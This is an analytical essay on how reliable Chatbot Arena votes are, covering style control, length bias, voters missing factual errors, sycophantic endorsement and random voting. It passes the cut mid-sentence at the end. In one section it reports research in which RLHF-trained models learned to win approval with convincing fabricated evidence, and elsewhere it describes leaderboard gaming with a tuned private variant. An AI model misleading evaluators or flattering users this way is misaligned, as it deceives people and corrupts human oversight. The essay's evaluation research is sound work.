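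The ceiling on agreement would need measuring again as models improve. *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026) reports results from fifteen listeners for each pair of synthetic speech clips. When the listeners were randomly split in half, the two halves' majority votes agreed only 53% of the time on four commercial systems, compared with 81% on an older dataset with more audible flaws. People may also be agreeing less often about battles between the best chatbots.

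### Benchmarks that copy the arena

Developers also use automatic benchmarks, in which a model replaces the human voters as judge. Two well-known ones are AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, which draws its prompts from the arena. Researchers have validated both by showing that they rank models much as the arena does.

*Auto-Arena* (2024) is typical in treating arena scores as "a trustworthy indicator" of human preference. It reports that, across nine models, Arena-Hard correlates with the arena ranking at 0.86, MT-bench at 0.83 and a length-corrected version of AlpacaEval at 0.82. It presents its own method's correlation of 0.92 as an improvement.

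These correlations can't show that the votes are reliable. If researchers keep the benchmarks that match the arena and revise or drop those that don't, the remaining benchmarks will match it whether or not the voters chose well. Arena-Hard's agreement with the arena is therefore not independent evidence for the votes. The correlations do show that the arena ranking isn't random, because no benchmark could reproduce a random order. But if voters consistently preferred long answers, a benchmark could reproduce that ranking too.

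Tests with fixed answers are a more independent check on the votes. On the same nine models, the correlation with crowd votes was 0.56 for MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 0.37 for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. These lower figures aren't much evidence against the votes, because nine models is a small sample and people use chatbots for many things besides exam questions.

Shared biases cause the same problem with single votes. In Frick and colleagues' data, always picking the longer answer matched 59.8% of votes but found the correct answer only 46% of the time on questions with an answer key. A judge that favors longer answers could therefore agree with voters more often while being right less often. Reward models trained on votes can learn this bias directly. *CSPF* (2026), for example, adapts its method to one set of arena votes and tests it on another, so any bias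 common to both sets would raise its score.

### Are model judges closer to experts than crowds are?

If AI judges matched experts better than ordinary people do, a disagreement between a judge and a voter would count against the vote. Some recent evidence suggests they may. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated text-classification tasks from 14 political science studies with 13 models, 165 crowd workers and three trained coders. Recent models agreed with the trained coders about as often as those coders agreed with each other, while crowd workers agreed with the coders substantially less often.

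Much of the disagreement was over the same texts, whoever was judging, and clearer instructions reduced it among both people and capable models. This matters for arenas, where voters get almost no instructions. However, the three trained coders were the study's authors. The task also differed, since everyone in the study sorted texts into categories using a written codebook, while arena voters choose which answer to their own question they prefer.

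AI judges can also err in the same direction as a crowd. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared two model judges with expert ratings of news summaries, using Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read like kappa. The judges' agreement with the experts was between 0.48 and 0.64 on coherence, consistency and relevance, but −0.42 and −0.11 on fluency. Paid crowd workers also had negative agreement with the experts on fluency, at −0.39. The judges may have done worse on fluency partly because their instructions penalized formatting problems and the summaries were all in lower case.

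Both studies used paid crowd workers, who only roughly represent arena voters. LMSYS's 2024 test used real arena voters, and GPT-4 had little advantage over them. Averaged over both experts and both pairs of models, GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 78.8% of battles, and the voters agreed with the experts on 76.9%, a difference well within the margin of error.

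## Do longer and more formatted answers win votes?

Voters usually pick the longer of two answers. For *RSI Arena* (2026), Huang, Wang and colleagues ran a small arena in October 2026, partly at a conference in San Francisco. Visitors compared answers from eleven chatbots, ten trained by AI agents and one from the chipmaker NVIDIA. The longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long.

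Scale AI runs an arena in which registered users compare two answers in the middle of an ordinary chat. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) gives a similar picture: an answer won 67% of comparisons when it was 2,000 tokens longer than its rival and 20% when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. (A token is a word or part of a word, and 2,000 of them make about 1,500 English words.)

These win rates don't show that voters reward length itself, because better models may write longer answers. The longer answer would then tend to win even if voters ignored length.

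### How style control works

Chatbot Arena uses style control to try to separate the effect of an answer's length and formatting on votes from the effect of its content. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced the method to explain why OpenAI's small GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low.

The platform first counts four features of each answer: its length in tokens and its numbers of headers, list items and bold passages. For each feature $f$, it then takes the difference between the two answers as a share of their total:

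$$\frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}$$

Dividing by the two answers' combined length makes the difference proportional. A 20-token gap counts as 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but as 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20 tokens.

Next, the platform rescales each difference so that one unit is one standard deviation, a measure of how much the difference typically varies between battles. The rescaled differences, $z_1$ to $z_4$, go into the Bradley-Terry formula next to the models' scores:

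$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4)}}$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the models' scores, and each $\gamma$ is a coefficient for the pull of one style feature. (This version uses powers of $e$, so a score difference of 1 equals about 174 Elo points.)

The platform fits the scores and coefficients to the votes at the same time. It can separate the two because a model's answers are sometimes longer than its opponent's and sometimes shorter. If models tend to do better than usual in battles where they wrote more, the length coefficient goes up. Setting every $z$ to zero leaves only the scores, which predict how two models would do if their answers matched on all four features.

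LMSYS published these coefficients in August 2024:

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length affects votes much more than formatting does. When LMSYS left length out of its regression, the coefficient for lists more than tripled, presumably because answers with many list items also tend to be long.

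The adjustment was optional at first. It has been the leaderboard's default view since May 2025, according to Huang and colleagues.

### Two equal models, one of them wordier

Suppose models A and B have the same style-controlled score and format their answers alike, but A's answer is longer by one standard deviation. A's chance of winning is then

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.249}} = 56\%$$

An answer two standard deviations longer than its rival wins 62% of the time. LMSYS didn't publish the standard deviation, so we can't convert that difference exactly into words or tokens. If the standard deviation were 0.3, an answer three times as long as its rival would be about 1.7 standard deviations longer and would win 60% of the time.

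A 56% win rate is worth 43 Elo points, far more than the gaps between neighboring models at the top of the leaderboard.

Style control does the same calculation in reverse. If A beats B 64% of the time, the unadjusted gap is 100 points. If A's answers are also typically one standard deviation longer, style control attributes roughly 43 of those points to length. The remaining 57 points correspond to a 58% win rate.

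### The models that moved in 2024

Apart from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the models below are the ones whose overall rank changed most when LMSYS switched the adjustment on:

| Model | Unadjusted rank | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024 preview) | 11 | 16 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023 preview) | 16 | 14 | 8 | 11 |
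| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The changes were similar on hard prompts, where Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th, GPT-4o mini fell from 4th to 11th, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first.

The formatting coefficients are small, but they mattered for some models. Adjusting for length alone moved Claude 3 Opus up two places, and adjusting for formatting as well moved it up another four. A model that uses much less formatting than its rivals is at a slight disadvantage in almost every battle. Many models also had similar scores, so a few points could move a model several places.

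### Tone and emojis

Style also includes emojis and tone, which LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added to the regression in April 2025. An AI model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, sorted the answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time.

Very negative answers also beat negative ones 65% of the time. Arena suggests this happens because users ask a chatbot to roast them and are disappointed when it holds back.

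These win rates probably overstate the effect of tone, because LMArena had noticed that newer models were more expressive, and newer models also tend to be better. In the full regression, the coefficients for tone ranged from −0.043 for negative to 0.029 for very positive, compared with 0.238 for length. The coefficient for emojis was close to zero, at −0.004, which doesn't support Surge AI's complaint that voters favor them. However, emojis and a cheerful tone often go together, so the tone coefficients may include some of the emojis' appeal.

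Flattery is harder to measure than length or formatting. In a personal analysis of the 140k release, Liu (2026) scored each answer for flattery using simple text features and found that the score had no significant effect on which answer won. This is weak evidence, since a simple score would miss most subtle flattery, such as going along with a user's mistaken assumption. None of the platform's controls measures how confident an answer sounds, either, so they don't adjust for any votes a model wins by stating its guesses as facts.

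### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reports that a version of the model had reached second place on Chatbot Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. That version was an experimental variant that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the model it released.

The platform responded within days, in a statement that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. It said Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made the customization clearer. The platform published more than 2,000 battle results, added the released model to the arena and changed its policies to prevent similar confusion.

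The released model ranked far lower. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reproduces an April 11 post by a user who found it in 32nd place. It ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time.

Meta doesn't seem to have broken an explicit rule. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the platform didn't specifically forbid customized models and that Meta had entered this one under a name ending in "Experimental". But readers weren't told that the result didn't apply to the model they could download. In an interview that Willison quotes, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later explained the released version's lower rank by saying that it "actually has no tuning for that at all". In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue that the wider practice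 of testing private variants let a few developers try several versions and publish only the scores they liked.

Style control would have revealed only a small part of the problem. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, it moved the experimental variant from second place to fifth, still far above the released model's 32nd. Most of the variant's gain therefore seems to have come from something other than length, headers, lists and bold text. Tone may account for some of it. The tuning may also have made the answers more helpful, in which case the variant deserved some of its extra votes.

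### When length carries content

LMSYS warned in 2024 that its analysis was observational and might miss other causes. For example, a model that works through a reasoning problem step by step will write more and may also be right more often. If voters choose its answers because they are correct, the regression can still attribute some of those wins to length, and style control then removes points that the model earned by being correct.

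Two models in Huang and colleagues' arena show how hard it is to tell whether this has happened. After a first round of voting, each AI agent was given its chatbot's battles and had three more days to improve the chatbot. The agent running on GPT-6 Astra cut the median length of its chatbot's answers from 519 tokens to 305. The chatbot went from 21 points behind NVIDIA's model to 93 points behind in the scores without style control, but the two were level both before and after the change in the scores with style control.

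Style control may have correctly excluded the loss if voters simply disliked short answers, but the shorter answers may instead have left out things people wanted. In a short extra round between the two models, NVIDIA's won 39 of 65 battles and lost 18, so voters who saw both tended to prefer it.

DeepSeek's agent raised its chatbot's median answer from 61 tokens to 508. Even with style control, the gap to NVIDIA's model shrank from 207 points to 35. Sixty-one tokens is two or three sentences, which is too little for many questions, so the longer answers probably contained more of what people needed. But style control may also have adjusted too little for such a large change, because it treats each extra unit of length as having the same effect.

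The regression also assumes that the effect is the same for every prompt. Someone who asks for the capital of Peru probably wants a shorter answer than someone who asks for a business plan, but both battles get the same length coefficient. Arena ran into a version of this problem in August 2025, when it found that style had different effects on its search leaderboard. It made unadjusted scores the default there while it studied those effects.

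Style control adjusts the models' scores but not the individual votes. A vote for a padded answer over a better short one stays in the data unchanged. Anyone who uses the votes to test a model judge or train a reward model therefore gets labels that carry the full effect of length, unless they correct for it themselves.

### Is it a bias or a preference?

There is a good case that style's influence on votes reflects a legitimate preference. Arena asks visitors which answer best fits their needs, and a clear layout or an extra example can make an answer more useful. LMSYS wrote that for human preference "it's not just what you say, but how you say it". A company that wants to know which chatbot its users will like should probably look at the scores that aren't adjusted for style, because its users will see the answers with their formatting.

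Favoring longer and more formatted answers is arguably a bias, because voters can see length and layout before they read anything. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper by the makers of the French government's arena, says that some users may not read both answers carefully and may go by length, tone or formatting instead, but that this is hard to separate from real preference. Such a bias does more harm when a voter needs a correct answer. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji found that raters preferred answers with factual errors to answers that were too short.

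A finding from Scale AI also suggests that some style effects may not reflect a considered preference. Users of its arena favored answers that took longer to load, even after Scale AI adjusted for length and formatting, although presumably nobody wants to wait. Scale AI suggests that users take a delay as a sign of careful thought, but adds that some unmeasured difference between the answers could be responsible.

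Researchers could test whether formatting itself wins votes by showing some visitors an answer with headers and bold text and others the same words as plain text. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomized trials of this kind. Length would be harder to test because shortening an answer usually removes content too.

Even a clean result wouldn't show whether voters chose the formatted version for a good reason, such as finding it easier to read, or because it looked more authoritative. To find out, researchers could ask the same people to vote again after reading both answers in full and trying to use them. Choices that stayed the same could fairly be called preferences, but if many voters switched to the shorter or plainer answer, their first votes were poor labels even by their own standards.

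### Has the pull of style changed since 2024?

The evidence doesn't show that it has faded. LMArena (2025) reported that the style coefficients had been fairly stable over time, in an analysis of votes up to July 2025. Huang and colleagues fitted the same kind of regression to both rounds of their arena in October 2026 (95% margins in brackets):

| Feature | Chatbot Arena, 2024 | Huang and colleagues, first round | Huang and colleagues, second round |
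|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 (−0.036 to 0.370) | 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559) |
| List items | 0.031 | 0.294 (0.118 to 0.485) | 0.222 (0.065 to 0.366) |
| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 (−0.190 to 0.174) | 0.117 (−0.016 to 0.252) |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.223 (0.030 to 0.445) | −0.007 (−0.162 to 0.164) |

The 2024 coefficient for length lies within the margins of error for both rounds, so these results are compatible with no change in the effect of length. Lists had a clearly larger effect than in 2024. But each round had fewer than 1,100 usable votes, and the models were unusual because some gave very short answers. One standard deviation may also be a bigger difference in this arena than in Chatbot Arena, which would raise the coefficients even if voters' habits were the same.

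Formatting may matter more, relative to length, when the models are closely matched. Liu tried to predict the winners in the 140k release from 11 style features alone. Given a random winning case and a random losing case, the predictions ranked them correctly 65.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This fell to 58.5% when the models had similar overall win rates. In those battles, the weight on word count was 76% lower, while paragraphs and bullet points became more important. In the French arena, bold text correlates with votes more strongly than any other formatting feature, according to *What Wins a Vote?* (2026).

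Liu goes too far in concluding that the top of the leaderboard has become "a beauty pageant". A rate of 58.5% leaves most of the outcome unexplained, and a closely matched pair could be two weak models as well as two leading ones. The votes also date from the spring and summer of 2025, so we can't use them to judge how much formatting matters between the current leading models.

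## Can voters tell when an answer is wrong?

People often ask chatbots about things they don't know, which makes the answers hard to judge. Arena voters see no reference answer and, unlike the Berkeley students who rejudged votes for LMSYS, aren't told to look anything up.

Some answers are easy to check. A programmer can run both pieces of code, although a program that works on two test inputs may fail on a third. Someone who asks about her own field can often judge the answers from memory. If two answers give different opening dates for a bridge, a voter knows that at least one is wrong, though not which, but she gets no such warning when both make the same mistake. Citations don't guarantee that an answer is right, because the linked page may not support the claim. Omissions are also hard to notice. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people who read flawed chains of reasoning missed omissions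 more often than any other kind of error. Those who missed an error trusted the answer about as much as people who had read a sound one.

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) includes a fact-check of 50 conversations that users had rated. Most were about recommendations, feelings or opinions, and only 12 answers made factual claims. Nine of those contained at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as a slightly wrong figure or an invented book title credited to a real author. Two users picked the option with the most mistakes. Another user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until it made something up. The sample is tiny, but the expert's success suggests that spotting errors depends a lot on what the voter already knows.

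### Votes on questions with a right answer

*Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared votes in the 140k release with correct answers. On prompts with an objective answer, one model was right and the other wrong in 23% of cases. Voters chose the right answer in 74% of those cases.

Ignoring ties, we would see the same 74% if about half the voters recognized the right answer and the rest picked at random (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.5 = 0.74). This is only a rough guide, because length and layout also sway votes, so the rest probably didn't pick at random.

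In the other 77% of cases, both models were right or both were wrong, so correctness couldn't decide the vote. Voters therefore passed over the only correct answer in about 6% of all battles on such prompts (0.23 × 0.26). That is a fairly small share of the votes, but an error rate of one in four is high for someone using a vote to find out which of two conflicting answers is true.

Even the 74% may overstate how well voters can spot wrong answers, because some of them asked questions they could already answer. Jung and colleagues found 205 versions of "How many 'r's are there in strawberry?" in the data. People who ask this are usually testing the model and know the answer is three. Voters would presumably do worse on questions they need a chatbot to answer.

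### How much accuracy affects a vote

Most prompts don't have a single right answer, but their answers can still contain errors. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas estimated how many votes a model loses because of such errors. They used 128,317 English battles between 105 models, from the 100k and 140k releases.

An AI model, GLM 5.2, scored the accuracy of every answer from 0 to 10, with instructions to ignore style, length and helpfulness. A 10 means every checkable claim is correct and any code would run. A 6 or 7 allows for a minor error or an unsupported claim, and a 0 or 1 means the answer is fundamentally wrong. A voter could catch the mistake in one answer that scored 5 by reading carefully, because it said that China's college entrance exam takes place on the last weekend of June, then gave the dates for two recent years as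 June 7 and 8.

When the two answers had different accuracy scores, the more accurate one won 58% of the time, counting ties as half a win. This rose to 64% when the answers were in different score bands (0–3, 4–6 and 7–10).

These raw rates mix accuracy with everything else that differs between two answers. To separate them, Fradkin and colleagues fitted a choice model, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula and lets tastes vary from user to user. Leaving out a small effect of position, the value of an answer to a user is

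$$V = m + g - w \, L(s)$$

Here $m$ is the general appeal of the AI model that wrote the answer, and $g$ is the appeal of the answer's style. $L(s)$ is the loss from an accuracy score of $s$ instead of 10, and $w$, which averages 1, is the weight the user puts on accuracy. If the user doesn't reject both answers, the answer whose value is higher by $d$ wins with probability $1/(1 + e^{-d})$, as in style control. Values are in logits, the same unit as the style coefficients.

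For a user with average tastes, an answer that scores 7 beats an otherwise similar answer that scores 3 in 73% of cases, but a perfect answer beats one that scores 7 in only 57%. Voters therefore seem to penalize serious errors fairly reliably and small ones only slightly.

### When the flawed answer is longer

If everything else is equal, an answer that is one standard deviation longer has a 60% chance of winning (a gain of 0.39 logits). Fradkin and colleagues measured length on a logarithmic scale. A tenth of the answers had 81 tokens or fewer and a tenth had 1,700 or more, so an answer one standard deviation longer is probably about three times as long.

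Suppose a voter compares a perfect answer with a longer one that scores 7. The longer answer loses 0.29 logits for its errors and gains 0.39 for its length. It comes out 0.10 ahead and wins about 52% of the time. The same calculation for other scores gives:

| Accuracy score of the flawed answer | Loss in logits | Wins against a perfect answer of equal length | Wins if it is one standard deviation longer |
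|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.13 | 47% | 56% |
| 7 | 0.29 | 43% | 52% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 38% | 47% |
| 3 | 1.3 | 21% | 29% |
| 1 | 2.9 | 5% | 8% |

Extra length can make up for a minor error but not for a serious one. A voter could sensibly accept one wrong date to get a fuller answer, but the vote is the same if she never noticed the date. Style control doesn't separate these cases because it doesn't measure whether the answers were right.

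### Not caring or not noticing?

In the main estimates, 16% of users put no weight on judged accuracy, while a user at the 75th percentile weighs it 1.6 times as heavily as the average user. The 16% figure assumes that nobody prefers less accurate answers. Estimates made without that assumption fit the votes equally well, and in those, 10% of users mildly prefer less accurate answers.

Fradkin and colleagues also fitted a model that divides users into three groups, and it predicted held-out votes slightly better than their main model. About 35% of users gave accuracy almost no weight, 48% gave it about a fifth of the average weight, and 17% gave it 5.3 times the average. At these weights, a user in the last group would choose a perfect answer over one that scores 7 about 82% of the time, and a user in the middle group only 51%. Most of the information about accuracy would come from about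 a sixth of users.

Voters in the other five groups may still care about accuracy, because someone who cares but can't spot the error will vote like someone who doesn't care. The same person may also belong to more than one group, since the analysis treats every battle as independent and doesn't track voters across battles. A programmer, for example, might belong to the 17% when she asks about code and to the 35% when she asks about tax.

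Errors also lose a model fewer votes on prompts where long, heavily formatted answers tend to win. When this tendency is one standard deviation stronger, a perfect answer beats one that scores 7 only 54% of the time.

### How far to trust the accuracy scores

These estimates depend on the accuracy of the AI judge's scores, and the judge saw only the prompt and one answer. Fradkin and colleagues had a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, rescore 1,400 battles. With the sample weighted to represent all the battles, the two judges put an answer in the same band 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.60. They disagreed most on answers that the first judge put in the middle band, from 4 to 6. The second judge put 46% of these in the same band, 37% in a higher one and 17% in a lower one.

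If the judge's errors are random, they make voters look less sensitive to accuracy than they are. Some answers the judge scored 7 will have been flawless, and a voter who preferred one of them to an answer scored 10 made no mistake, so the 57% is probably a little low.

The estimates could also overstate how well voters detect factual errors. The judge also gave low scores to answers that failed to address a factual question, and on creative prompts it scored whether the answer followed the instructions. A voter can reject an answer that ignores her request without checking any facts. Some of the 73% win rate against answers that score 3 may come from failures like these.

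The battles also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models probably make fewer obvious mistakes. About 69% of the answers in the sample scored 7 or higher. Among ten of the stronger models, mostly from 2025, the share was 82%. If this improvement has continued, more battles now compare two mostly accurate answers, and votes are least informative about which answer is more accurate in those battles.

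### Experiments with known errors

Researchers can avoid relying on a judge by planting the errors themselves, as Wu and Aji did in 2023. GPT-4 wrote several versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, and the researchers edited them. Some of the major errors were absurd. One answer about stress, for example, recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

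The paid crowd workers barely lowered their ratings for these errors. Their ratings imply that a correct answer of about 100 words would beat one of the same length with several major errors only 59% of the time, and that the answer with major errors would beat a correct one half as long 58% of the time. Raters with at least a master's degree did much better, with corresponding figures of 83% and 31%.

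Arena voters may well be more attentive than the crowd workers, who hadn't asked the questions and had little reason to care about the answers. In the arena estimates above, voters do react much more strongly to answers with very low scores. However, the planted errors were far easier to spot than an invented book title.

A confident tone can also make errors harder to spot. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, instructed models to answer either assertively or cautiously. They compared crowd workers' error reports with their own careful checks of 300 examples for each type of error. The crowd workers missed some factual errors, and they missed more when the answer sounded assertive. When other workers rated the overall quality of answers, factual errors lowered the ratings much less than refusals to answer did.

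Arena votes don't show that voters reward confidence overall. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that, with accuracy and other features of style held fixed, assertive wording made an answer very slightly less likely to win. Tentative wording reduced the chance of winning by about twice as much, though the effect was still small. Confident wording may still help a model in battles where its answer is wrong, but that wouldn't be visible in these averages.

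In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied people who can't work out the answer themselves. They showed high school graduates AI answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly.

| What participants saw with the problem | Judged correctly | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
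|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 54% | 61% | 53% |
| The answer and an argument for it | 58% | 75% | 58% |
| The answer and arguments for and against it | 60% | 68% | 47% |

(The last column follows from the other two.) Random guessing would score 50%, so these participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, even though they knew their pay depended on it. An argument for the answer made them more willing to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. Each group made only about 200 judgements, so the differences between the rows could be partly due to chance.

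Chatbot answers usually come with a supporting explanation, so an arena voter is often in the situation described in the table's middle row. When the two answers contradict each other, her situation may be closer to the one in the last row, since each answer gives her a reason to doubt the other.

People also sometimes choose a false answer because the true one is dull. In *Fool Me, Fool Me* (2024), participants preferred a falsehood to an uninformative truth in 68% of 400 choices. The experimenters then asked them to verify specific sentences from the version they had preferred, and 85% of those who had chosen the falsehood answered correctly. Many people can apparently check a claim when asked, but arena voting doesn't include that step.

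### Emotional support

Some bad answers contain nothing that a voter could look up. For example, when a person complains about her sister, a chatbot may warmly agree that the sister is selfish, even though it has heard only one side and can't know that.

*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of agreement, which it calls endorsement. GPT-5.6 replied to about 3,000 Reddit posts from people venting or seeking advice. It replied to each post once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. Compared with the uninstructed replies, the friend replies endorsed the writer's view of events more often and offered fewer other ways of seeing the situation. The therapist replies did the opposite.

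The researchers then asked 94 American adults to rate 90 of these replies, with about three people per reply. Two raters with clinical training also coded 60 of the replies. The experts agreed on 30 instances of endorsement, and a majority of the lay raters caught 18 of those, or 60%. The lay raters gave the different replies nearly the same marks for helpfulness, from 2.73 to 2.87 on a scale from 0 to 4. A vote based on helpfulness would therefore be a very poor measure of how much a reply endorsed.

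With only 30 instances, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The experts also found endorsement hard to judge. They scored 0.40 for agreement on it, using a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, compared with 0.80 for agreement on how soothing a reply was. The lay raters scored 0.08 on a similar measure, so they hardly agreed with each other.

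Endorsing a user's complaint that her sister is selfish isn't always a mistake, because the complaint may be true. Chi and colleagues didn't measure whether such endorsements harmed anyone. Their lay raters were also reading replies to other people's problems. An arena voter knows her own situation better, but she may also enjoy being told she is right.

### Can training make errors harder to spot?

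If voters miss certain errors, training a chatbot to win votes could lead it to make more of those errors. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported an effect of this kind in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly.) The researchers built a reward model from Chatbot Arena votes and used it to train a small Llama model to answer questions about long stories. The model had to choose between two possible answers and argue for its choice.

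Paid evaluators then had three minutes to decide whether each answer was correct. Training raised their approval rate by 9.4 percentage points but hardly changed how often the answers were correct. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers that evaluators accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. After training, the model's answers contained more consistent arguments and more convincing fabricated evidence. Results were similar for programming, where evaluators had ten minutes and the training reward came from simple tests instead of arena votes.

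Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later re-examined the training in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). They reported that the code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable, and that the reward model never saw the stories at all. The model being trained could rarely find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognized it, so sounding persuasive was nearly the only way to raise its reward.

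When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer Llama model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. Wen and colleagues told them they had deliberately limited the reward model's information because real evaluators often can't check everything. That is true of many arena voters, but it doesn't justify hiding the full story from the model answering the questions. The original experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training on votes makes chatbots more misleading.

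The study is better evidence about the evaluators. They could consult the story, but they had only three minutes, and most people would need around 15 to read its roughly 5,000 tokens. Even before the training, they accepted nearly half of the wrong answers in that comparison. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human part of the study, so we don't know whether the properly trained model's remaining errors would be easier or harder for people to catch.

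## How much of the voting is careless or random?

Some voters read both answers carefully and still miss an error, while others may hardly read them. Nobody pays Chatbot Arena's voters to be careful, and Arena tells visitors in its FAQ that they can vote as many times as they like.

Suppose a visitor asks how her town could improve its buses, gets two similar lists of suggestions and votes for the one on the left. Her vote is careless if she barely looked at either list and clicked to find out which models wrote them. It is arbitrary if she read both, had no preference and picked one anyway. If she preferred the left-hand list because it started with fares, while her neighbor would have preferred the other, the two simply differ in taste.

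The site records the same thing whether a vote is careless, arbitrary, or the result of a real difference in taste. Asking the visitor to judge the same battle again would help identify real differences in taste, but careless and arbitrary votes would both change about half the time. To tell those two apart, we would also need to know how long the visitor spent reading or how close the two answers were.

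### What coin-flip votes do to a score

Suppose model X would win 75% of its battles with model Y if everyone read carefully, but 20% of voters flip a coin. X then wins

$$0.8 \times 0.75 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 70\%$$

of the votes. X is still ahead, but the gap shrinks from 191 Elo points to 147. Half of the coin flips land on the answer the voter would have chosen anyway, so only 10% of the labels are wrong by the voters' own standards.

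The same calculation for other cases gives:

| X's win rate with careful voters | True gap | Gap with 10% coin flips | Gap with 20% | Gap with 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 35 | 31 | 28 | 17 |
| 75% | 191 | 168 | 147 | 89 |
| 91% | 400 | 327 | 272 | 151 |

In a direct contest, X stays ahead as long as some voters read the answers. The main effect of random votes is that more votes are needed to establish the lead with the same confidence, about 56% more for a small lead if 20% of votes are random.

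We can't tell from a win rate alone how many votes were random. A 70% win rate could mean that careful voters preferred the model 70% of the time and no votes were random, that they preferred it 75% of the time and 20% of votes were random, or that they preferred it 80% of the time and 33% of votes were random.

Very lopsided pairs of models put an upper limit on the share of votes that are random. If 20% of votes are coin flips, no model can win more than 90% of its decisive votes. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) analyzed 74 pairs of models from the 55k release, each with at least 100 decisive votes. In the most lopsided pair, the stronger model won about 86% of them and the weaker model about 14%. The weaker model would win half of any coin flips, so at most about 28% of the votes on that pair were coin flips.

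The true limit on the share of random votes is probably a little higher, since the most extreme of 74 pairs likely owes some of its lead to luck. The actual share could be far below the limit, because the weaker model must have won some battles on merit. The limit also doesn't cover careless votes that aren't random. For example, someone who always picks the longer answer without reading may favor the stronger model.

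### Random labels in the 55k release

Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, tested how much random voting could disturb a ranking. They treated the 55k release as if every vote in it were correct, replaced some of the votes with random labels and ranked the 64 models again. They report the results for three models that they picked arbitrarily:

| Model | Original rank | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random |
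|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |

With 10% random labels, two of the three models moved five places. However, Llama-2-13b-chat fell two places at 5% and rose five at 10%. This looks more like chance in which votes the researchers replaced than a steady effect of careless voting.

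The three models also had few votes. Together they appear in less than 10% of the battles, so they average at most about 1,900 each. With 1,900 battles, a score has a margin of error of roughly 15 Elo points even if every voter is careful, which can span several ranks in the middle of a crowded table. Models on the November 2026 leaderboard average about 43,000 votes, so the same share of random votes would typically move their scores only about a fifth as far.

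The 10% figure is an assumption. Zhao and colleagues say they cannot estimate the real share of careless users because nobody had studied the motives or behavior of the average arena visitor. They describe platform defenses that include bot detection and a filter for very common prompts. These mostly keep out bots and do little about people who vote without reading the responses.

### Careful people who disagree

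Comparing voters with each other seems like an obvious way to find the careless ones. Zhao and colleagues tested this idea on open-ended questions such as "How can the education system be improved?" They recruited four computer science undergraduates who were keen on the subject, gave them unlimited time and let them ask for clarification. The students compared answers from pairs of models on five aspects of quality. Agreement between the four, measured with Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two judges), was as follows:

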